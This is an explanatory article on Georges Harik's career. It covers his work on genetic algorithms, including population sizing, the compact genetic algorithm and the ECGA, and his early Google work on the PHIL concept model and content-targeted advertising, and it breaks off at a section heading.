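# Georges Harik: genetic algorithms, early Google, imo and the road to humans&amp;

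## Harik's career in outline, and how a genetic algorithm works

Georges Harik is a computer scientist, entrepreneur and investor who joined Google in 1999, when it was a very small start-up. His doctoral research was on genetic algorithms, which are search methods inspired by natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and recombines them. At Google he worked on advertising systems and new products. He later founded the messaging service imo and became an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. In 2025 he co-founded the AI company humans&.

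Harik did research at the Illinois Genetic Algorithms Laboratory, part of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, from 1993 to 1997, according to The Org's *Georges Harik*, a profile on a website of company staff charts. His publications are consistent with this, starting with a 1993 paper he wrote with David Goldberg, the engineering professor who led the laboratory. The bibliography *Georges R. Harik*, from the CSAuthors database, lists at least eight papers by him from 1993 to 2006, including three from 1999, when he was already working in industry.

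He went to Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, in 1998, and then to Google, where he stayed until about 2005. He then turned to imo and investing. He also co-founded HS Labs, an open-source AI research laboratory, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Georges Harik*. humans& was three months old when it announced a $480 million first funding round on January 20, 2026. Harik led the round with the investment firm SV Angel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026).

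Harik did his research in Illinois, but his PhD is from the University of Michigan. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Georges Raif Harik* dates the degree to 1997 and lists two advisors, the Michigan computer scientist Keki B. Irani and Goldberg. Goldberg had also taken his doctorate at Michigan, in civil engineering in 1983, under John Holland, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David E. Goldberg*. Holland was the Michigan professor whose 1975 book did most to establish genetic algorithms as a field. A Michigan student who wanted to work on them would have had good reason to know of Goldberg's laboratory, but how Harik's arrangement between the two universities came about remains unclear.

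### Where the dates conflict

The Org lists Harik at Silicon Graphics from January 1998 to December 1999 and at Google from January 1999 to September 2003, which would mean he held both jobs throughout 1999. *The compact genetic algorithm* (Harik, Lobo and Goldberg, 1998), published at a conference in May 1998, gives his affiliation as Silicon Graphics in Mountain View, California. This evidence covers only the first half of 1998.

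The months in the profile are probably the problem. All three jobs start in January and two end in December, which suggests that someone entered only the years and the form filled in the months. Without the months, "1998 to 1999" and "1999 to 2003" fit together, and Harik changed employers at some point in 1999, probably early in the year. Pulse, a Nigerian news site, published a numbered list of Google's first employees in which number 13, an executive assistant, joined in May 1999. If Harik was among the first ten, he was most likely there by then.

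The World Economic Forum and The Org's *Meet The Team*, a piece on Google's early staff, both place Harik among the company's first ten employees. *AI Startup Humans&, a Believer in Humans, Raises $480 Million*, a news report, calls him employee number 7. "One of the first ten" is the safer description because early employee numbers are imprecise. Pulse, for example, lists Steve Schimmel, who worked on business development, in twelfth place but calls him the thirteenth employee in the same entry. Even for "one of the first ten", the agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because biographies of this kind often come from the person they describe and then get copied.

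2005 is the better supported year for Harik's departure from Google, though it rests only on a pair of years in a staff list. *Meet The Team* lists him there from 1999 to 2005, with a last post in product development. The Org's profile ends his time as a software engineer in September 2003, but that date more likely marks a change of job. The World Economic Forum gives him two other Google titles, distinguished engineer and director of Googlettes (new product efforts run inside Google somewhat like start-ups), so he clearly did not remain a plain software engineer throughout. me.sh's *georges harik*, a profile of uncertain authorship, also describes him managing engineers and helping to write a product plan.

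### How a genetic algorithm works

Sastry, Goldberg and Kendall, in *Genetic Algorithms*, trace the idea to work by Fraser in 1957, Bremermann in 1958 and Holland in 1975. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, explains that people have used these programs both to solve practical problems and to model evolution. Harik's research concerns problem-solving.

The first step is to write every candidate solution as a string of symbols, usually bits. Sastry and colleagues use the field's standard biological terms, in which the string is a chromosome, each position is a gene, and the value at that position is an allele. Mitchell's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Suppose a player remembers only the previous round. That round had four possible outcomes (both cooperated, only the opponent betrayed,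 only the player betrayed, both betrayed), so a complete strategy needs four bits, one for each outcome, and a longer memory needs more. With 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "betray", the string 1010 is the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

Fitness is the score that the algorithm tries to maximise. For the game, it could be the points that a strategy earns against a fixed set of opponents. The algorithm needs no information about the problem beyond the score of each string it tries. A large part of the method's appeal is that the same program can therefore work on both pipelines and game strategies.

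The algorithm starts with a population of random strings, perhaps a hundred, and computes the fitness of each. Then it selects parents. One way is to give every string a chance of selection proportional to its fitness, so that a string with a score of 4 gets picked twice as often as one with a score of 2. Another is to draw a few strings at random and keep the best, then repeat until there are enough parents. Either way, good strings end up with several copies and bad ones tend to vanish.

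Selection alone creates no new strings and would fill the population with copies of one that was there at the start. New strings come from crossover, which combines two parents. In one-point crossover, the algorithm cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. For example, cutting 110100 and 001011 after the third bit gives 110011 and 001100. In uniform crossover, a separate coin toss for each position decides which parent supplies the bit.

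The last operator is mutation, which flips each bit with a small probability, perhaps one in a thousand. It mainly restores values that the population has lost. If every string has a 0 in the fifth place, for example, crossover cannot produce a 1 there, but mutation can. The offspring then replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until time runs out or the strings are nearly identical.

The user still has to choose the population size, the crossover rate and the mutation rate. Although these settings have little to do with the problem itself, they strongly affect whether the algorithm succeeds, and Harik spent part of his research on how to choose them.

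### Building blocks, linkage and a four-bit trap

Crossover, which cuts up two good strings and joins the pieces, is usually said to help because good strings contain building blocks, small groups of gene values that together raise fitness. If one parent has a good group at the left end and the other has one at the right end, a lucky cut puts both into a single child. Crossover can then assemble a solution that no random string was likely to contain.

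This only works if the groups survive crossover, which can split genes whose values are useful only together. Linkage is the dependence between such genes. Harik and Goldberg (2000), in *Linkage learning through probabilistic expression*, instead define it as the ability of building blocks to bind tightly and travel as one when the algorithm recombines strings.

A small artificial problem illustrates the danger. Its candidate solutions are strings of four bits. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones.

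| Ones in the string | Number of such strings | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

Researchers call this a trap. The string of all ones scores highest, but among the other strings in the table, those with fewer ones score higher.

We can judge the first gene on its own by averaging the scores over every combination of the other three. The eight strings that begin with 1 score 2 (for 1000), 1 three times, 0 three times, and 4 (for 1111), for a total of 9 and an average of 1.125. The eight that begin with 0 score 3 once, 2 three times, 1 three times, and 0 once, for a total of 12 and an average of 1.5. So 0 looks better than 1 in the first position, and by symmetry in every other position too. Choosing the best value for each gene separately therefore gives 0000, which scores 3 rather than the optimal 4.

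Looking at genes in pairs or triples does not help. Strings that begin with 11 average 1.25, while those that begin with 00 average 2. Strings that begin with 111 average 2, while those that begin with 000 average 2.5. The ones have an advantage only when all four genes are considered together, so the building block here is the whole of 1111.

Suppose a genetic algorithm works on this problem with a very large population in which all sixteen strings start with equal shares, 6.25% each. It selects parents in proportion to fitness, applies uniform crossover to every pair, and uses no mutation. Selection first raises 1111, the best string, to 19.0% of the population, ahead of 0000 at 14.3%. Crossover then cuts 1111 to 8.6% but leaves 0000 almost unchanged at 14.0%. Most partners of a 1111 parent carry some zeros, so most of its children do too, and a child with three ones scores 0, whereas a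 child of 0000 that gains a single one still scores 2. After a second round of selection and crossover, 0000 is at 21.8% and 1111 at 8.3%. The share of ones in each position falls from 50% to 43% after the first round and 38% after the second.

With four bits, none of this matters in practice, because a computer can check all sixteen strings instantly. It matters when one long string contains many traps. Ten traps make a forty-bit string with about 1.1 trillion possible settings, only one of which has all ten groups right. Someone who knew which genes belonged together could test each group's sixteen settings separately, which would take 160 trials. The full title of Harik's thesis, *Learning Gene Linkage to Efficiently Solve Problems of Bounded Difficulty Using Genetic Algorithms*, refers to roughly this kind of problem, in which the string can be any length but only a limited number of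 genes depend on each other at a time.

The order of the genes also matters if the algorithm uses one-point crossover. A string of forty bits has 39 places to cut. If the four genes of a trap sit side by side, only three of those cuts separate them, so crossover splits the group about 8% of the time. If they sit at positions 1, 14, 27 and 40, every cut splits the group. An engineer who understands the problem can place related genes next to each other, but that takes away some of the method's appeal, which was that it needed only a score. Good ordering doesn't help with uniform crossover, which ignores position.

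Traps are deliberately misleading functions, and real problems may well be easier. Researchers use traps as a stress test, reasoning that an algorithm that can find groups of genes when every smaller clue points the wrong way should cope when some clues point the right way. *The Compact Genetic Algorithm* (Harik, Lobo and Goldberg, 1999) describes one of Harik's own methods, which is vulnerable to traps because it processes each gene independently.

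Alternatively, the algorithm can work out from the fitness scores which genes belong together, and then keep them together. This is linkage learning, the subject of Harik's thesis. The Illinois laboratory was still working on it seven years after he left, when Chen (2004) studied how to make it handle larger problems in *Extending the Scalability of Linkage Learning Genetic Algorithms*.

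## Harik's research: population size, the compact genetic algorithm and linkage learning

A genetic algorithm can lose good building blocks by chance if its population is too small, and it wastes time scoring extra strings if the population is too large. Harik worked on this problem with Cantú-Paz, Goldberg and Miller in *The Gambler's Ruin Problem, Genetic Algorithms, and the Sizing of Populations*, a 1997 conference paper that became a journal article in 1999.

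### How large a population must be

In the gambler's ruin problem, a gambler with limited money makes one-unit bets against an opponent until one of them has all the money. In Harik's version, the gambler's money is the number of copies of one building block in the population. In each contest, a string with the best version of the block competes against one with the second best, and the block gains or loses one copy. If the count reaches the population size, every string has the block. If it reaches zero, the block is lost permanently, because the model leaves out mutation.

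The gambler's starting money depends on chance. A particular block of k bits turns up in one random string out of 2ᵏ, so a population of N strings starts with about N/2ᵏ copies. The odds of each bet depend on the rest of the string. Selection compares whole strings, so a string with the better version of one block can still lose because its other blocks are worse. If p is the probability that the right string wins, the block takes over the population with a probability of about 1 − ((1 − p)/p) raised to the power N/2ᵏ. Solving for N, with some approximations, gives the sizing formula:

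N = −2ᵏ⁻¹ × ln(α) × (σ/d) × √(π(m − 1))

Here m is the number of blocks in a string, α is the acceptable probability of losing any given block, d is the difference in average fitness between strings with the best version of a block and strings with the second best, and σ is the standard deviation of the score a single block contributes.

The forty-bit problem made of ten four-bit traps has k = 4 and m = 10. The best setting of a trap scores 4 and the second best scores 3, so d = 1, and σ is 1.10 over the sixteen settings. If nine correct traps out of ten are enough, α is 0.1 and the formula gives a population of about 108, which starts with about seven copies of each correct block. The right string wins only 58% of the contests, but seven copies are usually enough to survive the early losses.

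The required population grows with the square root of the number of blocks, so forty traps need about 225 strings, roughly twice as many as ten traps need. Each extra gene in a block doubles the population if σ/d stays the same. In 1992 Goldberg, Deb and Clark published an earlier rule, based on the assumption that the algorithm could never recover from wrong decisions in the first generation. Under that rule, the population grows in direct proportion to the number of blocks, and the same ten traps need about 575 strings.

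The new formula holds only if blocks contribute equally and independently to the score and crossover does not create or destroy many of them. *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems* (2011) still describes problems of this kind as the only ones for which a theory of population size exists. A user with an unfamiliar problem also won't know k, m, σ or d, so the formula is more useful for explaining why runs fail than for setting up new ones.

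With Harik's parameter-less genetic algorithm of 1999, the user does not have to choose the population size, selection rate or crossover probability, according to the teaching slides *Parameter-less Genetic Algorithm*. In 1995, he had published a paper on restricted tournament selection, a selection method for finding several good solutions to one problem.

### Replacing the population with probabilities

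The gambler's ruin model follows a single count up and down. Harik and colleagues saw that for problems in which each gene can be judged separately, a program could simulate these counts directly, one per gene, and do without the strings. The result was the compact genetic algorithm (cGA), which keeps one number per gene, the probability that the gene is 1. It works as follows:

1. Set every probability to 0.5.
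2. Draw two strings at random, using the probabilities.
3. Score both strings to find the winner.
4. Wherever the two differ, move the probability by 1/N towards the winner's value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every probability is 0 or 1.

For example, four genes might each start with a 0.5 probability of being 1, with a step of 1/50. If 1101 beats 1010, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.52. The first doesn't change because both strings have a 1 there.

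If the score is the number of ones, a test problem called onemax, then the third probability has just moved the wrong way. The string 1101 was the better one, but its win also made its one bad gene more likely. Small steps leave time for later contests to correct such errors, as does a large population. A step of 1/N matches a population of N strings quite exactly, because replacing a loser with a copy of the winner changes a gene's share of that population by 1/N.

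The cGA can save a lot of memory. A stored population of 50 strings takes 50 bits per gene. The cGA instead stores a probability for each gene, which moves in steps of 1/50, so it can take only 51 values and fits into six bits. For a population of a million, the cGA needs 20 bits per gene instead of a million.

Other researchers had already replaced populations with probabilities. Population-based incremental learning, which Baluja introduced in 1994, also keeps one probability per gene, but attempts to match its settings to those of an ordinary genetic algorithm had failed. The cGA's main contribution was achieving that match.

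To test it, Harik and colleagues ran both algorithms on a 100-bit onemax problem with population sizes from 4 to 100, averaging 50 runs for each. The ordinary algorithm used uniform crossover and no mutation. The two algorithms got nearly the same number of bits correct and had to score nearly the same number of strings. In a further test on five standard functions, their results matched less closely on two, one with many optima and one with a noisy score. Both algorithms took a long time to settle on those two functions.

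They also got more comparisons from each scored string by comparing every string in a group with every other. Four strings give six comparisons this way, instead of the two they would give as separate pairs. The extra comparisons cause more errors, because the probabilities move further on the same evidence. On onemax, groups of four or eight still reached a given quality with fewer evaluations than groups of two, but groups of forty were too large.

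The cGA fails on traps. In the four-bit trap, with all probabilities at 0.5, there are 64 equally likely pairings of a string that begins with 0 and a string that begins with 1. The string that begins with 0 wins 34 of them, the string that begins with 1 wins 15, and 15 are ties. The first probability therefore drifts towards 0, and so do the other three. A smaller step, which simulates a larger population, makes the drift steadier and the wrong answer more certain.

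Harik and colleagues saw this in a test with ten three-bit traps. When only two strings competed at a time, neither the cGA nor the ordinary algorithm could solve the problem, whatever the population size. Stronger selection helps, and the cGA can imitate it by drawing several strings and letting the best one beat all the others. But the chance of drawing all three correct values of a block is 1/8 at the start, so selection has to multiply good blocks more than eightfold to make up for this. In the ordinary algorithm, a block survives uniform crossover with probability 1/4, so the threshold is four. Even above the threshold, the population needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem.

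### Genes that can move

Harik had tried to deal with linkage more directly in his 1997 thesis by letting the arrangement of the genes evolve along with their values. In this linkage learning genetic algorithm, each gene carries its own number, so its meaning doesn't depend on its position. The genes lie on a circle, separated by stretches that code for nothing. In crossover, the program cuts a segment from one circle, inserts it into another and deletes the resulting duplicates. Genes close together usually move in the same segment.

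The circle also holds both values of each gene. The program reads it clockwise from the point of insertion and uses the first value it finds for each gene. Suppose the value 1 for some gene sits a quarter of the way round the circle, clockwise, from the value 0. The program finds the 1 first if it starts in that quarter and the 0 first if it starts anywhere else, so the gene is 0 with probability 75%. Harik and Goldberg call this probabilistic expression.

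It makes the values settle more slowly. Selection acts directly on the genes' values but only indirectly on their arrangement, so in an ordinary algorithm the values settle before the genes have time to move together. Here the losing value stays on the circle and can return later.

In their 1996 paper *Learning Linkage*, Harik and Goldberg had identified two ways in which linkage tightens. A compact block is more likely to fit into one segment and spread to other strings. A block that survives an insertion can also become more compact when the program deletes material between its genes. Harik and Goldberg measured linkage by adding up the squares of the gaps between a block's genes around a circle of circumference 1. For four genes, the sum is 0.25 if they are evenly spaced, 0.4 on average if they are placed at random, and close to 1 if they are bunched together.

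The method worked well when the blocks differed greatly in importance. It solved a 76-bit problem made of 19 four-bit traps with steeply rising weights, and spent about the same time on each trap. With equal weights, the population it needed grew exponentially with the number of traps. In *Linkage Learning via Probabilistic Modeling in the Extended Compact Genetic Algorithm (ECGA)*, Harik, Lobo and Sastry (2006) cite the thesis when they write that the most advanced methods of this kind had only marginally succeeded in justifying the computation they required.

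### Learning linkage as a probability model

The extended compact genetic algorithm (ECGA), which Harik first described in a 1999 technical report, leaves the genes where they are. It is based on his conjecture that learning linkage is the same problem as learning a good probability model of the better strings. If a population contains only 0000 and 1111 in equal numbers, the cGA's four separate probabilities are all 0.5, and seven out of eight new strings will be neither of these. A model that treats the four genes as one group has learned their linkage and produces only 0000 and 1111.

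A more detailed model is not always better, however. One that puts all the genes into a single group can only copy strings that are already there, and the search stops. Harik needed a rule for when to join genes, and he took it from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data. For a population of N strings, the total has two terms:

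model = log₂(N + 1) × the sum over groups of (2ˢ − 1)

population = N × the sum over groups of the group's entropy

Here S is the number of genes in a group. The first term is the space needed to write down how often each setting of each group occurs. The entropy in the second term is the average number of bits needed to record one string's setting for a group, if common settings get short codes. It equals the sum of −p log₂ p over all settings, where p is a setting's frequency.

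If a population has eight strings of two genes, four of them 00 and four 11, treating the genes separately takes 3.17 × 2 = 6.3 bits for the model and 8 × 2 = 16 for the population, a total of 22.3. Joining the genes takes 3.17 × 3 = 9.5 bits for the model but only 8 for the population, since one bit is enough to tell 00 from 11. The total is then 17.5 bits, so the ECGA joins them. If the population instead had two copies each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, joining the genes would raise the total from 22.3 to 25.5 bits, so the ECGA would keep them separate.

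In every generation the ECGA selects good strings and starts from a model in which each gene is its own group. It tries joining every pair of groups, keeps the join that shortens the description most, and repeats until no join shortens it further. Harik, Lobo and Sastry illustrate this with eight strings of four genes, in which the first and third genes always have opposite values. Joining those two cuts the description from 44 bits to just under 40, and any further join takes it above 41. The algorithm then builds new strings by drawing a setting for each group as a whole.

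Joining pairs works even on traps, where pairs of genes point to the wrong answer, because the ECGA checks whether two genes vary together, not which of their values score best. After one round of selection in proportion to fitness on the four-bit trap, 24% of the strings begin with 11, compared with the 18% expected if the genes were independent. Selection creates this correlation, so if selection is too weak, the ECGA finds no groups and fails.

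Harik, Lobo and Sastry compared the ECGA with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which again used uniform crossover, on ten four-bit traps. Neither program had any information about the groups. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Population | Ordinary algorithm: traps solved | Ordinary algorithm: evaluations | ECGA: traps solved | ECGA: evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 740 | 4.0 | 750 |
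| 500 | 5.1 | 5,100 | 9.3 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 15,600 | 10.0 | 7,300 |
| 100,000 | 8.8 | 3,790,000 | not listed | not listed |

To solve about nine traps, the ordinary algorithm needed about 950 times as many evaluations. It also needed a population far above the 108 predicted by the gambler's ruin formula, mainly because uniform crossover keeps breaking up the blocks that the formula assumes will survive. In one successful run, the ECGA's first model had several wrong groups, one of which joined the fifth, eighth and twenty-eighth genes. Two generations later, the model had all ten groups right.

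In further tests with 2 to 20 traps, the number of evaluations grew roughly as m^1.5 × log m, where m is the number of traps, while the number the ordinary algorithm needs grows exponentially.

The ECGA cannot represent overlapping groups, because its model allows each gene to belong to only one group. On large problems, the search for a model can take longer than the scoring. Because the ECGA joins groups two at a time, it can also miss a pattern that appears only in larger groups. Suppose selection leaves 80 strings of three genes, 20 each of 000, 011, 101 and 110. The description takes 259 bits with the genes separate and 204 with all three joined. But any two of the genes look independent, and joining a pair raises the total to 265, so the ECGA leaves all three separate.

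### Do ordinary genetic algorithms use building blocks?

Harik, Lobo and Sastry describe a vigorous debate about why ordinary genetic algorithms succeed. Some think the algorithms can deal effectively only with single genes, while others think they also put together larger building blocks.

Harik's results give the first view some support. On onemax, the cGA, which ignores groups, did as well as an ordinary algorithm with uniform crossover, and that ordinary algorithm did badly on traps. Harik and colleagues replied that with other kinds of crossover, users supply part of the linkage themselves, because they tend to put related features next to each other in the string. They thought this was probably one of the main reasons simple genetic algorithms succeed in practice. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

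The ECGA experiments show that learning groups helps a great deal when a problem consists of separate groups. They can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers designed the test problems to have this structure. Applications are more relevant to that question, and Harik, Lobo and Sastry list successful ones in forest management, quantum chemistry and stock trading. However, these successes don't prove that learning groups was responsible for the results.

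### Later work

Both algorithms became standard examples of estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a probability model of good solutions and sample new solutions from it. Rastegar and Hariri (2009) classify these algorithms by how much dependence between genes their models allow, and put the cGA in the class that allows none.

Sastry and Goldberg (2004) reused the ECGA's method of finding groups in *Designing Competent Mutation Operators via Probabilistic Model Building of Neighborhoods*. They ran it once at the start, then took the best string and tried every setting of each group in turn. On traps this needed fewer evaluations than the full ECGA, and the advantage grew with the number of traps. They point out that finding the groups once suits problems whose groups matter about equally, and that other problems would need repeated searches.

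Abbass, Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Oiling the Wheels of Change*, applied the ECGA to problems that change during the search. The best string in their trap functions switched between all ones and all zeros every five or ten generations, so every correct value became wrong while the groups stayed the same. After each switch, both versions of their algorithm started again from random strings. Performance dropped less in the version that used the old groups for its first round of crossover than in the one that discarded them.

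The parameter-less algorithm has lasted too, at least as a benchmark. In *Investigation of the Exponential Population Scheme for Genetic Algorithms*, Lin and Yu (2018) compared their own way of setting population sizes with what they call the Harik-Lobo scheme. Their method needed between 19% and 33% fewer evaluations on three newer algorithms.

Harik, Lobo and Sastry regarded linkage learning as a small part of a more general goal, representation learning, in which a program transforms a problem into a form that is easier to solve. They suggested that a search for short descriptions could also find such transformations. By the time their chapter appeared, Harik had worked on another kind of group, clusters of related words, in the Google system PHIL.

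## At Google: learning concepts from text, advertising and new products

The ECGA finds groups of genes whose values occur together in good strings. At Google, Harik and the engineer Noam Shazeer built a system that finds groups of words that occur together in text. They named it Phil, short for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner, because the name sounded friendly. A Google engineer named Phil kept getting emails about the system and begged Harik to change its name, according to Steven Levy's book *In the Plex*, quoted in *Google’s Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018), a post from the blog SEO by the Sea.

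### How PHIL models text

In *Method and Apparatus for Characterizing Documents Based on Clusters of Related Words*, Harik and Shazeer (2014) assume that people have ideas in mind when they write, and that each idea makes certain words likely. The patent goes back to an October 2002 filing. A companion patent, granted in 2007, covers how the model learns.

The model is a network of nodes that are each either active or inactive. Some nodes stand for words or for fixed phrases such as "palo alto", whose meaning doesn't come from "palo" and "alto" separately. Others stand for concepts, which Harik and Shazeer also call clusters. A universal node at the top is always active. Links run down from it to the clusters, and from clusters to words or other clusters. The weight of a link determines how likely an active node is to activate the one below.

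In their first example, one cluster becomes active with probability 0.1. It then produces the word "elephant" with probability 0.5 and "grey" with probability 0.4, so it produces both in 2% of texts. A second cluster links to "grey" and "skies". The two clusters explain why "grey" often occurs with "elephant" and with "skies", although those two words rarely occur together. "Grey" belongs to both clusters, an overlap the ECGA could not have represented.

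When several active clusters link to the same node, each has an independent chance of activating it. If the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the node stays inactive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 and becomes active with probability 0.496.

Fixed probabilities work poorly when texts vary in length. A cluster for the states of the US should be able to produce one name or all fifty, but if each name had a fixed probability of 1/50, the chance of all fifty would be about 1 in 10⁸⁵. Each active cluster therefore draws an activation level, A, and a link of weight W then produces its word with probability 1 − e^(−AW). With a weight of 0.02, an activation of 2 gives each state a 4% chance of appearing. An activation of 200 raises that to 98%, and the chance of all fifty to about 40%.

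### Learning from search sessions

Harik and Shazeer trained PHIL on several kinds of text, but their main example is the search session, meaning all the words one person types into a search engine in a day. They made up a session that includes "dustin hoffman", "autism" and "fast cars". The first two are connected by the film *Rain Man*, and the third is there by accident. Over billions of sessions, real connections recur far more often than accidental ones.

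The program has to work out the weights of the links and the concepts behind each session, since it observes neither. It starts by guessing the weights. It then uses them to estimate which clusters were active in each session, adjusts the weights to fit those estimates, and repeats. Harik and Shazeer do this with loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes pass each other estimates until the estimates settle. The method can count evidence twice, because a node's estimate can come back to it through its neighbours and be treated as new evidence. They accepted this because the method is fast and usually accurate.

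They could not do the calculation exactly, because the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. They estimated that the full network, with 5 million concepts, a million words and 5 billion sessions, would have 5 × 10²² links.

The program starts with only the universal node, nicknamed CANADA, and adds clusters as it reads. A session with enough words can become a new cluster. For example, a cluster created from a session containing "california", "palo alto" and "berkeley" can gain a link to "san francisco" if a later session contains "california", "berkeley" and "san francisco". The program keeps a link only if it is probable enough and clearly stronger than the universal node's link to the same word. When it analyses a text, it skips most clusters. For the single word "office", one large model evaluated 12 clusters out of more than a million.

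They suggest, among other options, judging a new link by how simple the whole network would be with that link in it. This is close to the minimum description length principle that Harik had used in the ECGA, although they report that learning is not very sensitive to this choice.

The patent includes output from a model with 1,378,939 clusters. One of them contains "jobs", "job", "employment", "in", "job-search" and "careers". People looking for work often type "jobs in" followed by a place, which would explain the "in".

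### What "jaguar" means on a page

To describe a document, PHIL follows the links backwards from its words to the clusters that could have produced them, and estimates how likely each cluster is to have been active. This gives a list of numbers, one for each plausible cluster. In one version, PHIL multiplies each probability by the cluster's activation, so a cluster that accounts for many of the words gets a larger number.

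Suppose a small model has a cluster for cars, active in 2% of texts, and a cluster for wild cats, active in 1%. When active, the car cluster produces the word "jaguar" with probability 0.1, and the wild cat cluster produces it with probability 0.2. If "jaguar" is the only evidence, the two explanations are equally good, because 0.02 × 0.1 and 0.01 × 0.2 both equal 0.002.

Now add the word "dealer". The cars cluster produces it with probability 0.1. The wild cats cluster has no link to it, so if that cluster alone is active, "dealer" has to come from the universal node, say with probability 0.001. Multiplying again gives 0.0002 for cars and 0.000002 for wild cats, so cars are now 100 times as likely. If we allow for both clusters being active at once, the probabilities come to about 99% for cars and 4% for wild cats. With "prey" in place of "dealer" and the same numbers the other way round,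 wild cats would win just as clearly. (PHIL also counts missing words as evidence, which this example leaves out.)

Keyword matching would treat "jaguar" the same way on both pages. It also misses pages that use slightly different words. Harik and Shazeer complained that several leading search engines would not find a page with the words "cooking class palo alto" when the query was "cooking classes palo alto". Removing word endings would make the two match, but it is risky, because someone looking for the James Bond film *For Your Eyes Only* probably doesn't want a page with "for your eye only". Comparing clusters avoids the problem, since two texts can share a concept without sharing a word. For the query "palo alto restaurants", PHIL's active clusters included one for San Jose, Sunnyvale and Mountain View, which are all near Palo Alto.

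### PHIL and today's language models

Like PHIL, a present-day language model learns from ordinary, unlabelled text. But it learns by predicting the next word from the words before it, so word order matters. PHIL ignores order outside fixed phrases, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same text, and it can generate a set of words but not a sentence. However, an engineer can look up one of PHIL's concepts and read the words in it, while a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that are much harder to interpret.

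Shazeer later co-invented the Transformer, the design on which most current language models are based, but his own recollection doesn't really support seeing PHIL as an early step towards them. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he had already done some language modelling in his spelling corrector of around 2001. He had not expected n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur, to become artificial intelligence. He said the exciting approach then seemed to be Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain events depend on each other. PHIL is a network of this type. Predicting the next word struck him as "the best problem in the world" only with early neural language models.

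### Who made content-targeted advertising

Content-targeted advertising chooses advertisements by the meaning of the page on which they appear. Google's version, AdSense, is free for website owners, who receive a share of what advertisers pay. It brought in $1.45 billion in the third quarter of 2007, a third of the company's revenue (Yen, 2007, *AdSense developer leaves Google*). Several people have a claim to developing AdSense. *Information Gathering by An Early Googler*, a profile on SEO by the Sea, describes Harik as a co-developer of the technology behind it and Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, as the developer of the original prototype. These descriptions can both be true, because the prototype was separate from the targeting method and the finished product.

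There were at least two prototypes. Buchheit recalled adding targeted advertisements to an early version of Gmail in the first half of 2002, perhaps in March or April, when about 100 Google employees were using it. People at Google had discussed the idea before and dismissed it as unworkable. Marissa Mayer, Gmail's product manager, remembered him using an open-source program to analyse the text, but Buchheit said all the code was his own.

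Jeff Dean, another early engineer, built the second prototype in late July 2002. He testified about it in a patent trial, *Function Media, L.L.C. v. Google, Inc.* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2010). While looking through a thousand web pages to improve Google's search results, he had noticed that many carried advertisements unrelated to their text, such as credit card offers on pages about knitting. In three or four days he wrote a program that read a page and picked suitable advertisements. The program took about five seconds and showed the advertisements in a separate window.

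On his second day of testimony at the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, Dean said he had heard no talk before July 2002 of launching a product to put advertisements on other companies' ordinary web pages. This is compatible with Buchheit's account, since his advertisements appeared inside Google's own email service. Neither prototype seems to have used PHIL. Buchheit wrote his own code, and Dean called his own methods fairly simple.

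Harik has a much stronger claim to the targeting method. Dean explained that the full system first works out which categories a page belongs to. It treats an advertiser's text and keywords as another document, assigns categories to that too, and looks for matches. An auction then picks from the matching advertisements based on relevance and the advertisers' bids. Dean agreed with Google's lawyer that he had used the term "clusters" for part of this analysis. He also said that if an advertiser supplies only the keyword "jaguar", for example, Google might put an advertisement about the animal on a page about cars.

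All this fits PHIL well, and Levy identifies PHIL as the technology that powered AdSense. Many people had instead credited Applied Semantics, which Google bought as it was finishing the system. Google took the name AdSense from Applied Semantics' own product. Susan Wojcicki, a Google executive who worked on the product, said in a deposition for another case that she did not believe Google had used Applied Semantics' technology. She was apparently speaking as Google's representative, so she was not a neutral witness. Ruling out Applied Semantics also does not by itself prove that Google used PHIL.

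*PHIL*, the abstract of a talk by Datta, a Google employee, describes the method as learning concepts by learning an explanatory model of text. Her slides from April 2005 list its uses, including comparing the concepts in queries, documents and advertisements, and guessing whether one word is a misspelling of another. The case that PHIL was AdSense's targeting method is therefore good, though it rests mainly on Levy. Shazeer has as much claim to the method as Harik does.

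A broader patent, *Serving advertisements based on content* (Anderson, Buchheit and colleagues, 2006), covers finding advertisements relevant to a page and combining the two. Its eight inventors, including Buchheit, Dean, Harik and Narayanan Shivakumar, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most.

Other people turned all this into a product. Buchheit recalled, with some uncertainty, that Shivakumar led the engineering team and that Wojcicki was the product manager. He believed the system was running on some websites in the second half of 2002. Dean and several colleagues wrote the design document that year. Their design made the product easy to adopt because a website owner only had to paste a few lines of code into a page. The visitor's browser then fetched the advertisements directly from Google.

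Gokul Rajaram, a product manager who joined in January 2003, told Yen that at the start of AdSense "it was just me and four engineers", and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wanted it launched that June. He also said that building a matching algorithm was still the next step, which seems inconsistent with the work of 2002. This may be partly because AdSense came in two forms. Google's staff dealt personally with the website owners who used AdSense Direct, while AdSense Online was self-service. Rajaram's team probably built the self-service form. Neither he nor Buchheit named Harik as a member of the product team.

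### AdWords Online, the Search Appliance and the patents

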